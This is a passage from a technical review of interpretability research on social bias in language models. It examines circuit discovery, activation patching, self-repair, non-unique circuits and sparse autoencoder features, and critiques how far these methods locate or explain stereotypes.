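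So the ranking does find edges that matter more than others, by a factor of two in GPT-2 Small and about four in Llama-2, but it is harder to say how much of the bias those edges carry. In Llama-3, patching 10% of the edges reduced the bias no further than patching 1%. Perhaps the remaining two thirds of the bias lies elsewhere. Or perhaps the corrupted prompt, the one with "abc", scores two thirds as high as the original. In that case, no amount of patching could have reduced the score by more than a third, and the top 1% of edges already carries everything the method can detect. That would be good evidence for localisation, but choosing between the two explanations requires the corrupted prompt's score. In GPT-2 Small, the reduction grew from 3.2% to 14.8% as the researchers went from patching 1% of the edges to 10%, so in that model the top 1% does not carry all the bias the method can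 detect.

### Changes after rewording

A circuit that carries a bias about Afghans should still carry it when the sentence is reworded to begin "As expected, Afghan people are so". But Chandna and colleagues found minimal overlap between the top edges for the original wording and this one. For gender, they found substantial overlap between "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". If overlap followed meaning, the nationality sentences would have overlapped more, since they mean nearly the same thing and the gender sentences do not. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the models represent gender more consistently.

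A simpler explanation is that the circuits follow the form of the sentence. The two gender sentences differ only by two word substitutions, which leave the other words in place, whereas adding "As expected," shifts every later word. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this kind of dependence in grammatical tasks unrelated to bias. They took 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects, and worked out a separate circuit for each one. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group and almost not at all between groups. In one case, they patched a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence into another sentence, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

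Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can take countless forms and the model may use a different circuit for a new form. The same doubt applies to a bias that people express in countless ways.

Some of the instability may also come from the bias itself. In GPT-2 Large, the number of nationalities with a positive lean fell from 139 to 69 when the prompt began with "As expected,", so at least 70 nationalities lost their positive lean. Chandna and colleagues search for edges separately in the positive and negative groups, so their searches under the two wordings covered rather different sets of nationalities. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-2 had the same split of 216 to 8 under both wordings.

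Two wordings of the same nationality bias shared few top edges, which weakens another of Chandna and colleagues' conclusions. They infer that the representations of different biases are "modular and specialized" because nationality and gender shared few or no top edges. The lack of overlap may only be because "Afghan people are so" and "The doctor did a mistake" are different sentences.

Prama and colleagues changed only the pronoun. The "we" and "they" circuits had 76% of their top 300 edges in common in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Random sets of that size would share less than 1%. Prama and colleagues warn against concluding from these four models that larger models generally separate "us" and "them" more, because the models also differ in architecture, vocabulary and training data.

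### Changes after fine-tuning

Both teams fine-tuned their models on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the test prompts, and then searched for the important edges again. Chandna and colleagues report that these edges changed noticeably in all three models, although the training did not change the bias. If the edges can change while the behaviour stays the same, a list of edges describes one version of the model and may be out of date after further training.

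Prama and colleagues found that the share of edges a model kept after further training varied widely between models. After the Shakespeare training, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top 300 edges for the "we" prompts, Llama-3 kept about half and Llama-2 kept 2%. GPT-2 Large kept 10% of its edges for the "they" prompts. The researchers also tried a debiasing procedure that trains the model on example answers and on preferences between answers. After this procedure, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its edges. Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for the "we" prompts but 84% of those in a circuit computed from both kinds of prompt together. GPT-2 Large kept much of each separate circuit but little of the combined one.

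I would hesitate to read much into any single one of these percentages.

Three hundred edges are 0.9% of the connections in GPT-2 Small but 0.06% of those in Llama-2, so small changes in the ranking can push many edges off the list in the larger model. Wu and colleagues note that, even without any training, a standard version of the method finds noticeably different circuits when researchers draw a fresh sample of prompts of the same kind. Neither bias study reports how much its top edges change between two such samples, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from fine-tuning.

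*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis (2025)* found that fine-tuning adds and deletes edges mostly in the middle layers and barely changes the shallow ones. Prama and colleagues found most of their bias edges in the middle and late layers, so there is some independent reason to expect real change in those edges after fine-tuning.

Shared edges also don't show whether a circuit found in one version of a model will work in another. Owusu and colleagues tested this for anchoring by comparing base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The two versions shared about 65% of their top edges, and the important edges stayed at similar depths. But when the irrelevant number was low, the top 5% of edges in the base model Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.917 using the base model's own ranking and 0.291 using the instruction-tuned version's ranking.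 When the number was high, circuits often transferred well.

### Damage to other abilities

Chandna and colleagues next overwrote the top edges with activations from corrupted prompts and tested what else changed. When they overwrote 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, the bias on "Afghan people are so" and equivalent prompts fell by 35.9%. The model's score also fell by 22.6% on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and by 20.4% on a test of recognising names of people and places. They take this as a sign that the bias and these abilities share edges, which is often called entanglement.

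Their other results varied much more. When the prompt began with "As expected," the intervention reduced bias in Llama-2 by 35.4% and changed both language scores by 0.01%. In GPT-2 Large, the same wording reduced bias by 71.3%, but the grammar score fell by 4.7% and the name-recognition score by 3.4%. Without those two words, the intervention in GPT-2 Large increased bias by 8.9% and still lowered both language scores. For one gender prompt in that model, the grammar score fell by 10% and bias by barely 1%.

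The grammar test also altered the sentence more than the bias test did. For the bias test, the patched edges received activations from a sentence with one word changed, whereas for CoLA, the same edges received activations from a sentence in which the researchers had replaced every noun with "XYZ". Patching in those activations would likely cause some loss of grammatical judgement, whether or not the edges have anything to do with bias.

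Prama and colleagues included the control that the earlier study lacked. The table gives the percentage reductions after patching the top 1% of edges, with the figure for random edges after the slash. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short text.

| Model | Bias | Grammar (CoLA) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2 / 1.6 | 9.3 / 13.0 | 7.0 / 5.5 |
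| GPT-2 Large | 14.8 / 5.7 | 12.3 / 15.8 | 23.7 / 29.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4 / 6.3 | 18.2 / 16.4 | 64.2 / 65.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6 / 9.9 | 20.7 / 19.0 | 54.0 / 50.4 |

Overwriting random edges harms the language scores about as much as overwriting the bias edges does. The damage is therefore weak evidence about bias in particular, since overwriting 1% of a network's active connections is harmful wherever they are.

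The researchers also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is spread across at each step. Patching the bias edges raised it by 440 in GPT-2 Small and by about 101,000 in Llama-3, whose entire vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. At that level, a model has almost stopped predicting language. Prama and colleagues therefore call their patching a diagnostic and accept that some of the fall in bias may come from general disruption. In every model, however, patching the bias edges reduced bias more than patching random ones and raised perplexity less, which supports their ranking of the edges.

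Much of the entanglement may come from the size of the circuits' parts. An edge here joins whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of such large parts are hardly specific to any task. Across six tasks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six tasks were MLP blocks. The bias circuits look similar. In GPT-2 Large, the edge that Chandna and colleagues rank highest runs from the last MLP block to the output for every nationality and gender prompt they list, and that connection presumably matters for almost anything the model writes.

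Gentler interventions can do less harm, as the attention scaling used by Adiga and colleagues did. Prama and colleagues recommend trying gentler methods, such as adjusting activations along a chosen direction, and think that overwriting connections alone is unlikely to remove the bias safely.

### Questions outside both studies

Neither study determines what the important edges compute. Prama and colleagues describe an early pathway for group framing, a middle stage that routes information and a late region that evaluates it. They base these names on where the edges lie and which kinds of components they connect, but did not test what the activations represent. Chandna and colleagues do not examine whether the edges behind "he" for a doctor encode a stereotype about doctors or a general male default, which the results for 298 of the 320 professions would suggest.

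Both papers mention training data as a source of bias, but neither examines the text its models learned from. The fine-tuning experiments start with models that are already biased and measure how their edges change with more training, so they can't show what in the original training led a model to complete "Afghan people are so" with "poor".

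## Why a causal location is not yet an explanation

Better measurement would fix some problems with the bias circuits, such as the missing baselines, but not all. Even with exact patching and a well-chosen metric, researchers can miss parts that matter, or find one set of parts when several others would have passed the same test. Patching can also produce effects that never occur when the model runs normally. Most of the evidence for these problems comes from tasks simpler than social bias, where researchers have a clearer idea of the right answer.

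### When either of two paths is enough

Suppose two attention heads bring information from "doctor" to the end of the sentence. Head A carries a stored association between doctors and men, and head B carries information about the job's high status. A later MLP block favours "he" if it receives a signal from either head, and a second signal adds nothing.

| Change to the doctor sentence | Logit of "he" minus logit of "she" |
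|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Remove head A | 2.0 |
| Remove head B | 2.0 |
| Remove both heads | 0.2 |

Suppose two attention heads together produce nearly all of a model's preference. A researcher who removes one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces this problem to the definition of a cause behind such experiments, which is something without which the effect would not have happened. Neither head meets it, because the other would have been enough.

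Mueller adds that if one event depends on a second, and the second on a third, the first need not depend on the third. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one part of a network can influence a second part that matters to the output, yet have no measurable effect on the output. A search that keeps only parts with such an effect will miss the first part. In the small model Pythia-70M, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature (a direction in the activations that stands for one concept) for the next item in a sequence, with nothing leading into it. Mueller searched for what activates this feature, instead of what changes the output, and found earlier features that detect single numbers, lists of numbers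 and increasing sequences.

As with patching single heads, whether a search finds both heads depends on whether it breaks connections or restores them. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish OR gates, junctions where either input is enough, from AND gates, which need all their inputs. Searches that break connections miss part of an OR gate, and searches that restore them miss part of an AND gate. Gradient estimates such as edge attribution patching, when run in their usual direction, find no part of an OR gate, because a small change in one path makes no difference while the other is active.

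A search that deletes connections one by one finds only half of the gate. Deleting head A's connection has no effect, so the search removes it and then has to keep head B's. The resulting circuit reproduces the bias perfectly and suggests that the bias depends only on status.

Real language models do have backups. The standard example comes from a task called indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described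 the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it would have been an obvious explanation for backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Perhaps 30% of it came from the normalising operation, which divides the residual stream by its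 size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division makes the remaining contributions larger.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does, and that nothing switches on when a part is missing. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict, and the researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps rather than all at once. A backup that switches on would do nothing at first and then respond suddenly, but most of the later directions they tested responded almost linearly. Of 81 such directions, 52 were counterweights, whose support for the verdict grew as the signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin of the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model, but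 raised it by 3.9 once the researchers had pushed the signal far enough the other way. They had selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere in the network.

An ablation measures a part's contribution minus any compensation from the rest of the network. An attention head may therefore be a main source of a model's preference for "he" even if removing it barely reduces that preference.

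### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even an exhaustive search may find more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation. They used networks small enough to list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

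The researchers searched in two ways. Starting from location, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logical steps that each subnetwork's neurons could be carrying out, given their activations, which gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per subnetwork. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate procedures and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps, meaning that swapping the neurons' values changed the output exactly as the procedure predicted. Both procedures fitted perfectly, with 159 matches in total. One tiny network therefore had more than 45,000 acceptable explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

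When the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several functions at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

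It is uncertain how far this applies to bias in language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so rival explanations of a network that computes it must all predict the same outputs. Explanations of a bias can usually predict different outputs, as with the three computations that might produce "he" for the doctor, so testing new sentences can rule some of them out. New sentences are less useful for choosing between two locations, or between two procedures that give the same output for every sentence.

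In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each picked the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The researchers conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to perform a task, and that redundancy is part of how the model normally works.

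Their results leave some doubt about that last point. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or a circuit that works when the rest of the network is switched off can fail when the rest is active. The experiment shows that many subnetworks can do the task in isolation, but not that the intact model relies on all of them.

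Differences between circuits can also be superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and must produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but so did repeated extractions with tokens of similar frequency. Edges specific to one frequency band also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers checked their tests on small transformers trained to switch between two different rules, and the tests did detect a difference there.

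So the turnover of edges that both bias studies found after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that the mechanism changed. Testing this would require running the old circuit under the new conditions, as Owusu and colleagues did for anchoring. Such tests sometimes point to more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on the other. In some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, which suggests that the model handles the two variants differently.

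### Effects that an intervention creates

A whole head or MLP block carries many kinds of information, so researchers often patch only one direction in its activations, such as a direction that is supposed to stand for gender:

patched activation = b + (a · v − b · v) v

Here b is the activation in the current prompt, a is the activation from the other prompt, and v is the direction, a vector of length 1. The patch replaces the amount of v in b with the amount in a and leaves the rest of b unchanged.

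Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work through a path that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, which take the values x, 0 and x for an input x. The output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, and the second has a nonzero weight but stays constant. Now suppose v points equally along the first and second units, and we patch along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is the same output that an input of 5 would produce, although the patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

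They then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. In indirect object identification, the model must track which name came first. They used optimisation to find a direction that carries this information, once in the residual stream and once in an MLP block that earlier work had found to contribute very little. The table shows how far each patch moved the logit difference towards the wrong name (100% removes the preference for the right one) and how often it flipped the answer.

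| What was patched | Shift | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the portion that, like the first unit in the small network, cannot affect the output by itself. MLP blocks have many dimensions of this kind. In GPT-2 Small, the block's 3,072 hidden activations feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on those outputs.

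Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the optimisation procedure, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and regard the results as facts about how networks represent information. They applied the test to the third unit in the small network, which does carry the input. Without its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject even the correct answer. They also count a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failed search, and object to measuring success by the shift. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the shift is about 50% but the answer stays the same.

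The two teams agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search and got similar results, with success rates of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. Their objection to the metric matters especially for bias research, because most bias scores measure shifts in probabilities or logits. A researcher looking for a gender direction could easily count a shift of 46.7% as a success. Patching the whole block for comparison, as Makelov and colleagues did, would give the researcher reason to doubt that conclusion.

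### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the place that carries a behaviour is the best place to change it, using facts such as that Paris is in France. The researchers located 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using causal tracing, the form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise. They also overwrote each fact with a false one by editing the weights of an MLP block, and repeated this at different layers.

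Tracing did not predict where the edits would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13), and most layers showed almost no correlation. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The method scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which may have left little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

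They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They show that this kind of edit is roughly equivalent to patching a single direction, so it can work by opening a path the model did not use before.

These experiments used older models and located facts by adding noise, which Zhang and Nanda later advised against. More recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing found less. The LLaDA result does not contradict the 2023 result,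 because it compares layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts.

*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tested ways to predict the effect of steering, which means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction. The response to a small trial push was by far the best predictor of what stronger pushes would do, and knowing the location added little. Someone who only wants to reduce a bias may therefore learn more from trying a weak version of the planned intervention than from a map of the circuit.

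### How far better controls help

A location can still be a useful first step, because nobody can interpret every edge of even a small model, but a few dozen heads are manageable. Hase and colleagues say causal tracing revealed that MLP blocks at the subject's last token are important for recalling facts, and edits do work better there than at other tokens. They think tracing and editing answer different questions, so tracing can correctly show where the model carries information even if it is a poor guide to editing.

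Researchers can also test how well localisation methods find the components behind a behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, but no bias task. It measures how closely circuits of many sizes reproduce the full model's behaviour, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Random circuits scored around 0.7, and the best method for each model and task scored between 0.00 and 0.18. The benchmark does not test whether editing a circuit works, so it does not answer the question raised by Hase and colleagues.

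One of its results bears on redundancy. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching of one edge at a time identified the right edges less well than random guessing (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect), while the best gradient method scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. But they also note that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together, which is what happened with heads A and B. A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable inside a model, such as the position of the correct answer. In that part, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

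As another control, Chen, Yang and colleagues run the search in both directions, restoring and breaking, and compare the results. Connections found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found only by breaking belong to AND gates. To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove the known heads and measure how much more each remaining head then matters. In indirect object identification, this ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not expose the backups.

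Instability between searches is partly fixable too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects both improved the circuits in a competition based on the benchmark. Even if circuits are not unique, they are not arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the circuits for individual examples of a task draw largely on the same components, and that removing these does more harm than removing a random set of the same size.

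Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If it predicts what a model will do and lets people control that model, it may not matter that other explanations exist. This standard is reasonable for repairing a particular model but less satisfactory for finding a root cause, because two explanations that predict the same outputs may point to different causes in training. For example, a model could have learned an association with "doctor" from sentences about doctors, or a rule about status from sentences about judges and executives.

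Controls on location cannot decide between those two. They could show that heads A and B both matter and that each compensates for the other, but not that one carries an association and the other carries status.

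## Reading what the located parts represent

Researchers have to interpret the activations to find out whether head A carries an association with "doctor" and head B carries status. This is difficult because an activation is a long list of numbers, and a single number need not correspond to a single concept. The usual explanation is superposition. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the activations, nearly at right angles to the others. A neuron (here, a hidden unit of an MLP block) then contributes to many directions and responds to unrelated concepts.

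### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these directions. They attach it to one place in a finished model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list a, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

a = σ(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a · W_dec + b_dec

The function σ typically sets negative values to zero, and the matrices W and offsets b are learned. Each row of W_dec is a feature, a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and the matching entry of a measures how strongly that feature is active. The list a is typically 16 to 128 times as long as x, so an autoencoder for a model with 4,096 numbers at each position would have about 65,000 to 524,000 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features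 on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of a)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries to zero. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over thousands of features that would be no easier to interpret than neurons.

The sparsity penalty can hide a weak bias. Suppose the model's activation at "doctor" has a strength of 3.0 along a "medical job" direction and 0.15 along a "male" direction at right angles to it. For a direction with strength s, the loss is (s − a)² + λa, where a is the feature's activation and λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is smallest at a = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the medical feature gets an activation of 2.8 and the male feature gets zero. The model still has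 the 0.15 and may use it to choose "he", but the researcher sees no active male feature because the 0.15 is left in the reconstruction error. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways and reconstruct activations more accurately, but a short list of active features will always leave something out.

Zhang and colleagues describe further weaknesses. Some features never become active, and broad, common features can crowd out narrow, rare ones. Each layer usually needs its own autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. If researchers run the model on reconstructed activations, small errors can add up and change its behavior.

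The autoencoder's features also need labels, which a person or another language model writes after looking at the texts that activate each feature most. Plausible labels are easy to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can likewise yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence of what a feature represents unless the same procedure fails to produce plausible labels for a random network.

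### From features to a proposed computation

A list of active features doesn't explain how the model uses them. An attribution graph links them into a proposed computation for one prompt. The researcher runs the prompt, records which features are active and estimates how much each one contributes to every later feature and to the output:

contribution of feature i to feature j = (activation of i) × ∂(input to j)/∂(activation of i)

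This method resembles edge attribution patching, but its graph connects features instead of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Many versions use transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. These versions also fix the attention weights at their values for the prompt being studied, which makes the features' effects on one another close to linear. Removing the small contributions leaves a graph that a person can read.

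For the doctor sentence, such a graph could distinguish the three computations that patching could not tell apart. A path from "doctor" through "male" to "he" would suggest a stored association, a path through "high status" would suggest a rule about status, and a path through "person" would suggest a general default. The researcher could weaken the "high status" feature and check whether "he" becomes less likely in sentences about both doctors and judges.

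Even a good graph leaves several things unexplained. Reconstruction errors appear in it as unlabelled nodes, and if much of the preference for "he" passes through them, the labelled nodes show only part of the mechanism. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph can show that a head moved information from "doctor" to the end of the sentence, but not why it attended to "doctor". A reworded prompt may also need a new graph, and several graphs may fit the same prompt equally well.

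### Features behind stereotypes about jobs

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to test whether a model needs the same internal parts to recognise a group and to stereotype it. In five tasks, they gave Google's open model Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each word. In two tasks, it labelled 400 first names by race or by gender, which the model ought to be able to do. In two others, it labelled 41 professions by race or by gender, where any consistent answer is a stereotype. In the fifth, it labelled each profession with a level of education, from high school to a doctorate.

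They chose features to remove in two ways. Attribution selects the features that most affect the probability of the label the model writes. They estimated this effect with integrated gradients, the averaging method that also corrects edge attribution. Correlation selects the features whose activation most closely tracks a particular group, such as "Asian", whether or not they affect the answer. With each, they took the top 100 features in each layer, set them to zero and repeated the tasks.

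For names they measured accuracy. For professions they measured how far the distribution P of the model's labels was from a reference distribution R:

KL = Σ P(c) · log( P(c) / R(c) )

The sum runs over the possible labels c. For race and gender, R gives every label the same share. If the logarithm has base 2, as the size of the published scores implies, a profession that gets the same one of four race labels every time scores 2, and one whose labels are evenly spread scores 0. These are the results for race:

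| Features removed | Names labelled correctly | Race bias for professions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Attribution, from the name task | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Correlation, from the name task | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| In both of these sets | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Attribution, from the profession task | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Correlation, from the profession task | 81.1% | 1.011 |

Removing the attribution features from the name task reduced the bias by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by two percentage points. For gender, the same method reduced bias by 6%, and accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.0%. The model can therefore lose part of a stereotype and still recognise the group, which the coarse edits to bias circuits could not show. Features that merely track a group were poor targets, because removing those from the profession task damaged name recognition and made the bias worse.

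The education task reversed the ranking. Here R came from US labour statistics, and removing the attribution features increased the bias by 75.5%, while removing the correlation features reduced it by 30.7%. Shan and Mueller call the first result "prior collapse". Before the intervention, the model assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time, but afterwards it always assigned them a bachelor's. It had mostly assigned counsellors a master's, but now assigned them a bachelor's 86% of the time. The model had apparently used the removed features to distinguish professions, and without them it defaulted to its most common answer.

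The better score for correlation features may not be an improvement either. Before that intervention, the model gave every lawyer a doctoral degree, which is the level of the usual American law degree. Afterwards, more than half of its answers for lawyers were a bachelor's or a master's, which made them more varied but less accurate.

Shan and Mueller conclude that bias comes from task-specific mechanisms rather than from one internal marker for each group. The education result supports this well, because a method that removed stereotypes in one task removed useful knowledge in another. The effects also varied by profession. Removing the race features from the name task reduced the bias for engineers and sheriffs by more than 1.2 points each, but increased it for janitors and carpenters.

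One of their results fits less well. The attribution features from the name task reduced racial bias in professions more than the features from the profession task itself. Perhaps both tasks share features that strengthen whichever label the model is about to write. Weakening these would change the label for "engineer", where the model has little evidence, before it changed the label for a distinctive name. The collapse in the education task is evidence against this as a general explanation, because the answers for each profession became more uniform rather than more mixed. The main results also lack a comparison with randomly chosen features, although that comparison was very informative for the "us" and "them" circuits.

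#### What the labels leave out

The features behind the race and gender results have labels that seem unrelated to race or gender. Five high-attribution features are labeled as dates and timeframes, numerical details, programming syntax, scientific terminology and elements of code. Shan and Mueller interpret these features as signs of formal, technical language, which the model has learned to associate with competence and, through competence, with particular groups.

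Another interpretation, at least as plausible, is that features that respond to code simply help the model produce the list the prompts ask for. The prompts contain no scientific prose, but they strictly require one word, a hyphen and a label on each line, a format that somewhat resembles code and tables of data. Removing attribution features raised the perplexity of the model's output by 30% on average, partly because the formatting became messier. When the researchers reversed the format and asked for the label before the word, removing race features lowered accuracy on names and increased racial bias, whichever method they had used to select the features.

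A label such as "programming syntax" describes the texts that activate a feature. It doesn't specify what the feature adds to the residual stream, or which later parts use it and for what. Two features with the same label could have opposite effects on the probability of "he", and one feature could support a stereotype in one prompt and a correct answer in another.

Shan and Mueller also tried their interventions on 720 sentences in which the model had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of these, the right answer goes against the stereotype for the occupation. Removing the features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the other 480, calculated from the published figures, barely changed, from about 83% to 82%. These results are encouraging because the sentences are closer to ordinary language. But the other three selection methods did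 almost as well on the 240 sentences, scoring between 78.3% and 78.9%, even though two of them had not reduced gender bias in the profession task. The gain is therefore poor evidence that attribution found the particular features that cause the stereotype.

### A bias that comes from a missing concept

All of these methods look for something in the model that produces the bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a case where the problem may be something missing. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which had also been post-trained. They used explicit prompts to ask how far the model agreed that "black" is related to negative words, guilt or weapons. They also used implicit prompts, which didn't mention race, to have it pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model should reject the explicit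 statements and pair the words at random.

| Answers linking "black" to the negative item | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The aligned model looks much fairer than the base model on a standard questionnaire, but it is much more biased on the association task. The difference depends on whether the prompt is clearly about race. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit bias was only 38.5%. When they made clear that "black" and "white" meant colours, it was 93.6%, almost the same as in the ambiguous prompts.

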